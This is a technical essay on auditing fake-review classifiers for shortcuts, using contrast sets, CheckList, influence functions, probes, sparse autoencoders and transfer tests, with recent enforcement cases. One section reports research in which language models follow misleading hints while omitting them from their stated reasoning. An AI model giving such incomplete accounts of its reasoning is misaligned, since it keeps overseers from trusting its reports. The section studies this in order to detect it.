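Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned this into a general test in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts who know a dataset make small changes to its test examples without looking at any model's answers. These changes usually change the correct label. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on a set only if it gets every example right.

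On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the sets. People scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edited reviews were not simply harder. In most of the ten datasets, an edit took between one and three minutes.

For a fraud classifier, the expert can edit the account's record instead of the wording. For example, the expert can change the date of one stay so that it clashes with another, which gives a moderator a good reason to investigate. A classifier that has access to the dates should then raise its score.

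### CheckList and three tests for a review classifier

An auditor who edits real examples one at a time can try only a limited number of cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes CheckList, a method and program that generates many cases from templates, which are sentences with slots that the program fills from lists of words. CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with a known correct answer. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, and a directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite direction.

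One invariance test swapped place names in tweets about airlines and ran five models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. A model failed if its answer changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Another test added random links or usernames, which can serve here as a control edit.

| Model | Failures after swapping the place | Failures after adding a random link or username |
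|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Google | 20.8% | 13.4% |
| Amazon | 14.8% | 24.8% |
| BERT | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| RoBERTa | 6.4% | 7.4% |

Only Google's model was more sensitive to the place name than to a meaningless addition. The other models may have had no particular problem with places. Yang and colleagues' control edits are meant to test for this possibility. The models date from 2019 and 2020, so the failure rates don't describe current products.

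The same three types of test can be adapted to a hotel-review classifier:

| Type | Template | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | "Three nights at the {hotel} in {place}. The {feature} was {quality}." The place is Chicago, Denver, Boston or "town". | The decision is the same for every place |
| Minimum functionality | "My {companion} and I stayed {number} nights. The {feature} was {quality}." The account has no other reviews. | The site publishes the review |
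| Directional | "Lovely {feature}, would stay again." One account posts this for one, three, six or nine hotels on the same day. | The fraud score never falls as the number of hotels rises |

With six hotels, five features and four qualities, the invariance template produces 120 reviews in each of four versions. If many decisions change when the place is Chicago, the auditor has found a likely shortcut within minutes. The minimum functionality test needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on knowing who wrote the review. The site's policy can supply one, because the review contains nothing that the policy accepts as a reason for suspicion. This test also checks whether mentioning "my husband" or having a new account is enough to get an honest guest blocked.

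The directional test requires a classifier that has access to the account's history. A classifier that reads only the text will give all the copies the same score and pass, even though it can't detect the pattern. The auditor should also require the score to rise noticeably by the time the account has posted nine copies.

Ribeiro and colleagues caution that passing such tests doesn't prove a model is sound. A team at Microsoft that had already tested its model extensively still found many previously unknown faults in a session of about five hours. Templates also produce short, uniform reviews, which a classifier may treat differently from the reviews customers write. When a template test fails, the auditor should make the same edit in real reviews and measure how the classifier's output changes between each original and its edited version.

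## Checking training examples, internal features and a language model's stated reasons

Edits and word scores can miss a cue spread across a whole review, such as the style of paid writers or the mix of topic and phrasing that marks reviews from one website. An auditor can look for such cues in the training reviews that influenced a decision, in the network's internal features and, if the classifier is a prompted language model, in the reasons it gives for its decisions.

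### Which training reviews a decision depends on

Removing one training review and retraining the classifier shows how much a fraud score depended on that review. In the invented example from earlier, 240 fake and 100 genuine training reviews name Chicago, and a rule scores every review that names the city by the share of fakes among them, 240/340 or 0.7059. Removing a fake review that names Chicago lowers the score to 0.7050, and removing a genuine one raises it to 0.7080. Removing a review that does not name the city leaves the score unchanged. A reader who saw a list of the training reviews that affect the score might notice that they all name Chicago.

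Retraining a neural network thousands of times is too slow. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from robust statistics that estimates the effect without retraining. The influence of training example i on a decision is

influence(i) = ∇L(decision) · H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

L is the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇L(i) lists how the loss on example i changes with each of the network's weights. ∇L(decision) is the same list for the decision under examination, with the model's own answer treated as correct. H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying ∇L(i) by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how the weights would change if example i counted slightly more in training. A positive result means the model would be less confident in its decision without the example.

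The theory behind influence functions guarantees accurate estimates only for models whose loss has a single minimum, which excludes BERT. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) therefore checked the estimates by retraining. They trained one BERT model to judge the sentiment of film reviews and another to judge sentence pairs, each on 10,000 examples. For each test input, they removed a tenth of the training data, retrained the model, and measured the change in its confidence in its original answer.

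| Tenth removed | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive influence | −6.00% | −11.62% |
| Most negative influence | +0.17% | +2.01% |
| Influence near zero | −1.30% | +1.01% |
| Random | −1.67% | +0.13% |

The examples with the highest scores clearly mattered. The evidence that those with negative scores mattered is weaker, because the change for film reviews was smaller than its margin of error.

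Han and colleagues then used the method to look for a known shortcut, relying on the words that two sentences share. One test pair was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". The training pairs that most influenced the model's answer were not about offices, but the two sentences in each pair shared many words. Highlighting individual words could not have shown this pattern, because it lies in the relation between the sentences.

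To measure the pattern, Han and colleagues plotted each training pair's influence against its share of repeated words and fitted a curve with a squared term. A positive coefficient on that term means that repetition is common both among the training pairs that most strongly support the model's answer and among those that most strongly oppose it. The average coefficient was 0.0033 on test pairs built to share all their words, whichever answer the model gave, and 0.00065 on ordinary pairs. The model apparently reacted to the overlap even when it did not give the answer that overlap suggests. Han and colleagues caution that although a shortcut the model uses should appear among the influential examples, the model does not necessarily use every pattern found there.

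Scoring 10,000 training examples for one test input took about ten minutes on a single graphics card, even with two-thirds of BERT's layers frozen to save time. At that rate, checking 100 flagged reviews would take about 17 hours.

### Retrieving similar reviews

Similarity-based retrieval takes much less computation. The network converts each review into a list of numbers just before it makes its decision. The auditor stores these lists for the whole training set, computes the distance from each to the list for the review under examination, and reads the nearest reviews, which the network represents as most similar to it. Unlike an influence score, the distance does not estimate how the decision would change if a training review had been left out of training.

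With either method, someone still has to work out what the retrieved examples have in common. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) addressed this by also scoring the words in the retrieved examples. They tested the combination on film reviews whose text includes a rating such as "8/10". A BERT model relied on these numbers, and replacing each rating *n* with 10 − *n* changed its prediction on 34 of the 100 test reviews. Each method returned five words per review and succeeded if they included a number from 1 to 10.

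| Method | Reviews in which it found a rating |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on the test review | 78% |
| Influential training reviews, all words counted equally | 0% |
| Similar training reviews, words scored by gradient | 84% |
| Influential training reviews, words scored by gradient | 98% |
| Similar training reviews, words chosen by a classifier | 99% |

The classifier in the last row learns which words distinguish the highest-ranked training reviews from the lowest-ranked ones. It found the rating in only 48% of cases when the reviews were ranked by influence, so the results depend heavily on which methods are combined. Similarity worked better than influence for finding the shortcut of shared words. When words were scored by gradient, the top word appeared in both sentences in 71.6% of cases with similarity and 37.9% with influence.

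Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students in machine learning to find words that the researchers had planted in film reviews. For each method, the students saw ten misclassified reviews and could try their own inputs on the model. When shown influential training reviews without highlighting, they found 3.7% of the planted words, and most gave up early. They found 31.6% with highlighted words in the test review and 47.0% with highlighted words in the influential reviews. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier X-ray experiment, in which ranked training images helped only if someone knew to examine an image with a tag.

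The combined method can also find cues that nobody planted. On tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, the tokens it returned included the exclamation mark. Masking exclamation marks changed 7.6% of the model's predictions on tweets that contained them, while masking a random word changed 1.8%.

A fake-review audit has an advantage over these experiments if the collectors recorded each review's website, writer and date, because the auditor can list these details beside the text of each retrieved review. Suppose Priceline supplied 15% of the genuine training reviews, but 12 of the 20 nearest to a review that the model called genuine came from there, when chance would give about three. That would suggest the model was responding to the website, even if no word in the reviews identified it. The records don't help with the fakes in the Chicago collection, which all came from Mechanical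 Turk.

Similarity search takes so little compute that the auditor can run it for every honest review in the sample that the model flagged. Influence functions take more, but are worth running for the few dozen decisions that are still puzzling afterwards. Both methods require access to the training data and the network, so an auditor can't use them on a commercial model that they can only prompt.

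### What a probe can and cannot show

A network's hidden activations are the lists of numbers it computes while making a decision. A probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that an auditor trains on these activations to predict a property of the review, such as the website it came from. If the probe predicts the website well for new reviews, the activations contain information about the website.

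The network may still make no use of that information. Suppose its last layer holds two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 for Priceline reviews and 0 for TripAdvisor reviews, and the second, h₂, measures how suddenly the account began posting. The log-odds of fraud are

z = 0 × h₁ + 1.2 × h₂ − 1

A probe could predict the website perfectly from h₁, even though changing h₁ would never change the score. Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar difference between the cues in the data and the cues that a model relies on.

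Unused information is probably common, because language models absorb a great deal from general text before anyone trains them for a task. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a logistic regression on features of a language model that nobody had fine-tuned to recognise machine-written text. It reached an AUC of 97.1% on held-out data from the same collection. (AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.)

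A probe is therefore better for ruling out a cue than for showing that the model relies on it. The fraud score depends only on what reaches the last layer, so if several kinds of probe can't identify the website there, the score is unlikely to depend much on the website. One failed linear probe is weaker evidence, because the information might be present in a form that a linear model can't detect.

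The auditor should train a website probe on genuine reviews only. If all the fakes in a collection came from one source, a probe trained on both classes could succeed just by detecting the network's classification of each review. Probes take minutes to train once the activations are stored, so they are a sensible first check for any property in the collection records.

### Sparse autoencoders and the occupation classifier

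A probe can test only for properties that someone has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few items from a long list of directions, called features:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ

Here x is the activation, b is a constant, vᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the f values are zero. In the usual design, training minimises

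‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises errors, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. People or language models then try to name each feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

Because the features add up to nearly the whole activation, a researcher can set one to zero and run the rest of the network without it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this method to remove a gender shortcut from an occupation classifier. They built the classifier on top of a small language model, Pythia-70M, and trained it on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender and occupation matched perfectly in these data, so the classifier could predict the labels equally well from either.

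Marks and colleagues estimated how much the classifier's decisions depended on each feature and drew up a list of 67. They read the texts that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to occupation, including features that promoted language associated with women. They switched off all 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Matches the occupation | Matches the gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
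|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A perfect occupation classifier would match the gender 50% of the time in this test. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, automates the experiment and measures how much of the possible improvement an autoencoder achieves. By that measure, switching off the 55 features achieved 86% of the possible improvement ((88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9)).

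In the Chicago reviews, the writer's origin coincides completely with the label, as gender does in these biographies. A method that works under that condition is therefore attractive for fake reviews. But the researchers had built the gender shortcut themselves and knew what to look for, and irrelevant features are harder to recognise in fraud detection than in a test about gender. The autoencoders also left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and part of a shortcut could remain there.

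### Comparison with plain probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) later tested whether sparse autoencoders reveal anything that simpler tools would miss. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they trained probes on autoencoder features and on ordinary activations for 113 classification tasks. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and applied it to test data, as a practitioner who tried every method might. When autoencoder probes were among the options, they were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also did not help on average when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

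These probes read only the activation at the last token (a word or piece of a word). When Kantamneni and colleagues let the autoencoder probes use every token, the share of tasks on which they beat the plain probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could use every token too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, concludes that favourable and unfavourable results for text classification need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in their features, classifiers and points of comparison.

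An auditor cares more about finding shortcuts than about accuracy, and one of the 113 tasks tested that directly. In this task, which was to tell ChatGPT's text from human text, a single autoencoder feature had an AUC of 0.82 even though it responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. This led Kantamneni and colleagues to discover that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, which was a flaw in the data. They then ran a plain probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it scored punctuation highest. An auditor can likewise run a probe for "fake" over general text and read the top-scoring words, without training an autoencoder.

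The names given to features can also mislead. One feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it responded to the English phrase rather than the idea. Another identified Italian places almost perfectly, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Recent use on text classifiers

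Dugan and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a problem close to fake reviews. They fine-tuned language models to recognise machine-written academic peer reviews, and every detector they trained was almost perfect, which made them suspect the data. They kept only features whose descriptions let a language model predict fairly well how active the feature would be in a given text. The most influential of these features included the following:

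| Feature | Human reviews containing it | Machine-written reviews containing it |
|---|---|---|
| Double colon after a bold heading | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "Seem" or "seems" to express an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| Closing parenthesis followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |

The designers' list for fake reviews already excludes punctuation, but Dugan and colleagues leave open whether a detector of machine-written text should use punctuation habits that are consistent across contexts.

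They also had a language model paraphrase real texts to remove each feature. For the peer reviews, features with larger estimated effects tended to change the score more when removed (rank correlation 0.69 to 0.81). The correlation was weaker for a mixed collection of texts (0.36 to 0.62). In an informal check, about half the descriptions matched their features almost exactly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

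*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for searching thousands of features. A sparse autoencoder expanded a news classifier's 768 activations per token into 6,144 features, which the tool ranked by how often the classifier was wrong when they were active. Five PhD students who tried the tool found the rankings helpful, but some doubted the quality of the features, which they could not always interpret or reproduce with their own text. For a fake-review classifier, the natural choice is to rank features by the share of honest reviews flagged when each is active.

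Sparse autoencoders can also help find spurious correlations in training data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a search of a language model's training examples which found that mathematics questions in a particular format led the model to write "I hope it is correct".

However, training a sparse autoencoder from a different random start produces different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched features between pairs of autoencoders trained on the same image model. Removing a feature had nearly the same effect as removing its match for only 12% to 70% of matched features, depending on the model and settings. Results may differ for text models, but an auditor who blames one feature should check that a second autoencoder gives a similar result.

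Training an autoencoder and reading its features can take far longer than the other checks, though using a ready-made autoencoder, available for some open models, reduces the work. The method makes sense when counts, partial-input models and probes have not explained a fine-tuned network's suspiciously high score. It does not apply to linear models or boosted trees, because they have no hidden activations to decompose.

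### Reasons written by a language model

A prompted language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, often called thinking, before the answer the user sees. Both the stated reasons and the thinking may leave out what changed the verdict.

Researchers test this by inserting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions with six types of hint, all pointing to the same wrong option. One attributes that option to a Stanford professor, another states that the model chose it in an earlier conversation, and a third puts it in a tag that looks like an answer key. If the model switches to the hinted option without mentioning the hint, its stated reasons are incomplete.

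*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in neither its thinking nor its answer. Someone who read only the answers would have missed more than half of the hint's influence. The results varied widely with the type of hint. When the hint appealed to a professor's authority, the models acknowledged it in both their thinking and their answer in 58.8% of cases, but when it appealed to their own earlier answer, they acknowledged it only in their thinking in 72.2% of cases. Thinking and answer diverged in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

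The thinking is not a complete record either. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences without appearing in any of them. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting reasons into the thinking, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer, and testing whether the model discloses them. It concludes that the thinking affects the output but that models don't disclose this.

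None of these experiments used reviews, and a hint about the right answer is more conspicuous than a city name. A model's explanations might mention "Chicago" less often than they mention a professor, so the auditor needs to measure how often the classifier's own explanations mention the city. Suppose the auditor adds "in Chicago" to 400 reviews that the model classified as genuine, and the model then classifies 40 of them as fake. A harmless edit of the same length changes 12 verdicts, so the city probably accounts for about 28 of the 40. If the explanations mention the city in only five of the 40 cases, they omit it in at least 23 of those 28, or at least 82%.

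Conversely, a model's stated reason may include a detail that had no effect on its verdict. Stated reasons are still useful as suggestions because they are easy to collect and may include a cue that nobody had listed. If "vague praise" keeps appearing in them, the auditor can replace the praise in a sample of reviews with equally vague neutral remarks and see whether the verdicts change.

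## Testing on other writers, products and platforms

Attributions, edits and probes mostly use reviews from the collection the model was trained on. A transfer test runs the classifier, with its weights and threshold unchanged, on reviews from elsewhere, and it can catch a shortcut that nobody has identified. The task is still to tell fake reviews from genuine ones, but everything the shortcut depends on has to change.

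That condition is easy to break by accident. For example, testing on reviews of New York hotels will reveal whether a model relies on the word "Chicago", but not whether it recognises the style of Mechanical Turk workers if such workers also wrote the New York fakes.

### Hotels, restaurants and doctors

In *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, Li, Ott and colleagues (2014) varied both what the reviews were about and who wrote the fakes. They reused the Chicago hotel reviews and added reviews of restaurants and doctors.

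| Subject | Fakes by paid crowd workers | Fakes by employees | Customers' reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 400 positive, 400 negative | 140 positive, 140 negative | 400 positive, 400 negative |
| Restaurants | 200 positive | 120 positive | 200 positive, 200 negative |
| Doctors | 200 positive | 32 positive | 200 positive |

The 14 hotel employees came from seven hotels, and each wrote ten reviews praising their own hotel and ten attacking its biggest local competitor. Waiters and cooks wrote reviews praising their own restaurants, and 15 doctors wrote reviews praising themselves.

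To test transfer, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the single words in the Chicago hotel reviews and ran it on three other sets. Crowd workers wrote the fake reviews in these tests.

| Tested on | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York hotels | 79.9% | 79.4% | 75.8% |
| Chicago restaurants | 78.5% | 81.3% | 74.2% |
| Doctors | 55.0% | 53.7% | 72.5% |

The score fell by between two and nine points in New York, depending on the baseline. Ott and colleagues' single-word model had scored 88.4% on positive Chicago reviews, while a different type of model scored 81.8% when Li and colleagues trained and tested it on hotel reviews. The Chicago model therefore can't have depended entirely on Chicago's name and landmarks. Qu and colleagues' similar test, which also covered Houston and Los Angeles, produced a lower F1 score, 0.70 compared with 0.77 here.

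The result for doctors is barely better than guessing. With 400 reviews, the 95% interval around 55.0% runs from about 50% to 60%.

The good results for New York and restaurants don't show whether the model relied on the largest confound in the Chicago collection. In both tests, as in training, paid workers wrote the fakes and customers of a review site wrote the rest, so a model that had learned only to recognise paid workers could have passed.

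### When employees write the fakes

The employees' reviews make it possible to test whether a classifier is picking up on who wrote a review. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to tell employees' fake hotel reviews from crowd workers' fake hotel reviews, and it was right 76.2% of the time. Both groups were lying, so honesty can't explain any of that accuracy. The classifier was only a little more accurate, at 81.8%, when it separated customers' reviews from crowd workers' fakes. For restaurant reviews, accuracy was 77.4% for employees versus crowd workers and 81.7% for customers versus crowd workers.

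The correct accuracy may be nearer 80% than 76.2%, because a two-class accuracy should lie between the two recalls, and the published recalls are 80.6% for employees and 79.4% for crowd workers. More importantly, the two groups differed in several ways. The employees knew the hotels. They reviewed 14 hotels and the crowd workers 20, so hotel names could help to separate the groups. Each employee also wrote 20 reviews, and if one person's reviews were split between the training and test data, the classifier could have learned that person's habits. A test that kept each employee and each hotel in only the training data or only the test data would show how well the classifier separates the groups without these cues.

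Even so, if a classifier can tell two groups of liars apart nearly as well as it can tell liars from customers, a score of 81.8% against customers is weak evidence that it has learned anything about lying.

The best-known cue in the Chicago reviews was spatial detail, which genuine guests used more than workers paid to write fake reviews. This cue was also unreliable for the employees' reviews, because employees who praised their own hotel used many spatial words too. Their reviews contained even more nouns and adjectives than those of real customers, and fewer verbs and adverbs, the reverse of the pattern that Ott and colleagues had attributed to invention.

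When the same employees attacked a competitor's hotel, the spatial detail was missing. They were lying in both cases, so the detail most likely reflects knowledge of the building. However, praise and criticism may also call for different amounts of detail, and 14 people is a small sample. A model that counts "floor" and "bathroom" as signs of honesty could give a hotel manager's fake review a lower fraud score than a real guest's review. The designers had listed "few concrete details" as undecided. That cue may still help catch people who have never visited, but a review should not be judged genuine just because it has plenty of detail.

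Li and colleagues propose two cues that held for both groups of people who wrote fake reviews, exaggerated sentiment and frequent use of words like "I". These are better candidates than spatial detail, but both groups wrote at a researcher's request, and the hotel workers were told to praise or to attack, which could by itself produce exaggeration. Li and colleagues also warn that asking for a lie amounts to endorsing it, which may change the cues, and that trained writers might learn to avoid them.

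### What a fall in accuracy can mean

A classifier can do worse on new data even if it hasn't relied on a shortcut. Fraudsters may work differently there, the mix of fake and genuine reviews may have changed, or the new labels may be wrong. Overall accuracy can't separate these explanations, so the tester needs the share of fakes that the classifier catches and the share of genuine reviews that it flags.

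| Explanation | Usual pattern | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The model used a shortcut | It catches fewer fakes, flags more genuine reviews, or both | Edit the cue out of the original reviews and see whether the same fall appears |
| Fraud works differently | It catches fewer fakes but treats genuine reviews as before | Train a second model on the new data and compare the two models' cues |
| The class balance changed | Both rates stay the same, but accuracy, precision or F1 moves | Recalculate the scores with equal classes |
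| The labels contain errors | Both rates get worse | Ask investigators to confirm a random sample of labels, and score the model on that sample |

If a model catches 80% of fakes and flags 10% of genuine reviews, its accuracy is 85% and its F1 score 0.84 on a test set with equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews. On a site where one review in ten is fake, the same two rates give an accuracy of 89% and an F1 score of 0.59. Accuracy rises slightly and F1 drops sharply because the share of fake reviews is different, even though the model is the same.

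Random label errors pull accuracy towards 50%. If a model's true accuracy is a and a share e of the labels is wrong, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a at 0.85 and e at 0.20, the result is 0.71. The formula can also rule out an explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues' classifiers, trained on crowdsourced fakes, scored at most 54.9% on Yelp's filtered reviews. For random label errors to lower a score of 88.8% that far, about 44% of Yelp's labels would have to be wrong. No model could then score above 56% on those labels, but one trained on Yelp's own reviews reached 67.6%, so random errors can't explain the whole drop. Systematic errors still could, because a model can learn to reproduce a filter's consistent mistakes.

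A shortcut and a real change in fraud are the hardest causes to tell apart, because either can make a model miss fakes. Suppose the model catches 80% of the original fakes and 54% of those on a new site. The tester removes the city name from the original fakes, and the model now catches 56% of them. The city name accounts for 24 of the 26 percentage points lost on the new site. If the model still caught 79% after the edit, the tester would look for another cue or conclude that the new fraudsters write differently. The second model helps decide between those explanations, but it can also learn shortcuts, so the tester has to check its cues against the designers' list too.

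The doctor reviews show how far the two rates can take a diagnosis. When the classes are equal in size, the share of genuine reviews flagged follows from the published figures:

share flagged = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

When the classes are equal, the share of honest reviews wrongly flagged as fake is recall × (1 − precision) / precision. This was 17% for restaurants (0.742 × 0.187 / 0.813) and 62.5% for doctors (0.725 × 0.463 / 0.537). The model caught almost the same share of fakes in both, so nearly all of the failure on doctors came from flagging honest reviews as fake. A change in the balance of fake and honest reviews can't explain this, because the classes were equal. Label errors could explain it only if most of the customers' reviews of doctors were fake.

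Li and colleagues suggest that doctor reviews in general contain more of the features that the model counts towards "fake". There may also be a simpler reason. Several of the Chicago model's strongest signs of honesty were words such as "floor" and "bathroom", which patients have little reason to mention.

If a category of reviews, such as those of doctors, scores too high, the model may still rank fakes above genuine reviews within it. Accuracy at the old threshold would not show this, so the tester should also compute the AUC, which measures only the ranking. If the AUC is high but accuracy is poor, a separate threshold for that category would recover much of the loss, but if the AUC is near 50%, no threshold will help.

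Li and colleagues did not report AUC, but another of their models gives a hint. It treats the frequency of each feature f as a sum of separate influences:

P(f) ∝ exp( background + sentiment + subject + writer + interactions )

The additive model puts features common to all doctor reviews into its "subject" term, so they don't count as evidence about the writer. Using psychological word categories, the ordinary linear classifier flagged 96.5% of the fake doctor reviews and about 92% of the genuine ones, for an accuracy of 52.1%. The additive model reached 64.7% with the same categories, so the ordinary classifier probably failed partly because of a shift that affected all doctor reviews alike. The additive model did not help when the features were single words, and accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.0%.

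A model of the same additive type trained on doctor reviews scored 74.5%, so a gap of about ten points remained. Some cues had reversed direction, which changing the threshold cannot correct. Words about the past counted towards "genuine" for hotels but "fake" for doctors, and adverbs did the opposite.

### Fraud as providers organise it now

The paid workers of 2011 invented a stay, wrote the review and submitted it themselves. The Straits Times' *Competition watchdog takes action against fake review provider, 45 businesses* describes a case, announced by Singapore's competition and consumer watchdog on 30 September 2026, in which a provider used a language model to write reviews and paid people to post them on sites such as Google, Tripadvisor and Yelp. The provider ran two websites and served about 100 businesses. Investigators looked first at 47 of them, and 45 admitted buying fake reviews.

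Lianhe Zaobao's *45商家买假评论 竞消委采取执法行动*, a Chinese-language report on the same case, describes the method in more detail. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of how each step affects a classifier.

| What the provider did | Cue that it weakens |
|---|---|
| Varied the style and sentence structure | Nearly identical wording |
| Added references to Singapore and small deliberate flaws | Missing detail, and the even prose of a language model |
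| Opened some reviews with doubts that the service then dispelled | Exaggerated praise |
| Let businesses edit the text before posting | Ignorance of the product |
| Recruited people on Telegram to post, and warned them not to repeat a text | Duplicated text and accounts that a machine controls |

The provider also replaced reviews that a platform deleted, up to 30% of the number bought. If deletions are not random, replacement gradually fills the site with fakes that its filter misses. A classifier trained only on deleted fakes would then learn only from fakes the site could already catch.

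A reporter for CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* answered advertisements offering one or two Singapore dollars per review. The suppliers asked her to recommend six businesses as different as a funeral home and a hair salon. Her account belonged to a real person, so checks for automated accounts would not have flagged it. The odd mixture of businesses might have exposed it, but only to a classifier with access to the account's history.

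An identity check would not have settled an earlier Singapore case either. The watchdog CCCS reports in *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025) that a car-detailing business admitted posting fake five-star reviews for two years. The investigation began after a customer found reviews under her name that she had not authorised, and seven other customers confirmed that fake reviews contained their names.

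A high score on machine-written text is only limited evidence that a detector will catch such fraud. Schäfer and colleagues' detector worked on text from unfamiliar language models but failed on Reddit posts, news and film reviews. Those failed tests changed the subject and type of writing as well as the prompt, so they don't isolate the effect of the prompt. A site that faces a provider like the one in Singapore needs a narrower test that keeps the same kinds of business and the same language models but uses new prompts. It also needs a second set of reviews edited by someone who knows the business. If the detector fails only on the edited set, it was relying on traces that a few minutes of human editing can remove.

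American regulators describe fake reviews by employees much like those Li and colleagues collected. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, announced a suit against Digital Forensics Corporation, which sold help to victims of sexual blackmail. The FTC says a federal court halted the company's activities at the agency's request. According to The Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026), the complaint alleges that employees posted fake reviews and that the company paid others, including rideshare drivers, to do the same. In a separate case against a home-repair company, the FTC alleges that employees and relatives wrote fake reviews.

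The drivers' alleged task produced fake reviews with original photos, a cue that many people would trust. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *The Scam After The Scam* (2026) recounts the complaint's allegation that a driver collected company paperwork, went to a nearby empty office building, took a photo holding the papers in front of it, and posted the photo with a positive Google review. The photo and the person were real and the location was plausible, so a model that treats an original photo as evidence of a genuine visit would have lowered the review's fraud score.

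The complaint also alleges that the company suppressed criticism, partly by making refunds conditional on agreements not to disparage it. Money Talks News' *Young Men Were Sextorted*, a republished USA Today report, puts the alleged number of fakes in the thousands. The company's lawyers have said they will oppose the restraining order. If the allegations are accurate, an honest one-star rating would have been far from the average. Fake-review detectors commonly use distance from other people's ratings as a behavioural feature, which here would have made the victims' honest reviews look fake.

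Enforcement can supply test data that a laboratory can't. The Singapore businesses have to find and delete their fake reviews. If a platform saved copies of those reviews before deletion, with account histories and dates, it would have confirmed fakes written by a known method. But somebody caught these fakes, so testing on them can't show how a classifier performs on providers nobody has found.

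### Five ways to hold out reviews

In a minimal plan, the tester runs the test five times, holding out a different group each time. For each run, the tester trains a fresh copy of the classifier in the usual way on the remaining data.

| Held out by | How to divide the reviews | Shortcut that this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Keep every review of a business, and of its sister branches, on one side | Names, places and the vocabulary of one product |
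| Author | Keep all reviews by an account, and by accounts known to be linked to it, on one side | One prolific writer's habits |
| Platform | Take both fake and genuine test reviews from a site absent from training | A site's formatting, length limits and regular users |
| Month | Train on earlier months and test on later ones, using only labels known at the time of training | Events, seasons and one campaign's phrasing |
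| Writing method | Leave out one source of fakes entirely, such as employees, or language-model text from a new set of prompts | The style of one kind of fake writer |

The fake and genuine reviews in the platform test must both come from the new site. If a tester combines fakes from one site with genuine reviews from another, the test set has the same confound as the Chicago collection, and a model can pass by recognising the site.

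The test by writing method should use genuine reviews from the same businesses and months as the fakes. The training set should also stay the same size in each comparison, because a model trained on a third fewer examples may do worse for that reason alone.

Each test needs enough reviews to make the two rates meaningful. About 250 fakes give a margin of five points either way around a catch rate of 80%. Around a flag rate of 10%, a margin of two points takes about 860 genuine reviews. Both figures assume that the reviews are independent, and reviews by the same person are not. If each author wrote m reviews and ρ is the correlation between one author's results, n reviews are worth only

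n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a ρ of 0.2, the 280 hotel reviews by Li and colleagues' 14 employees would be worth about 58, and the margin around a catch rate of 80% would be ten points. It is better to recruit 100 employees for two reviews each than ten for 20.

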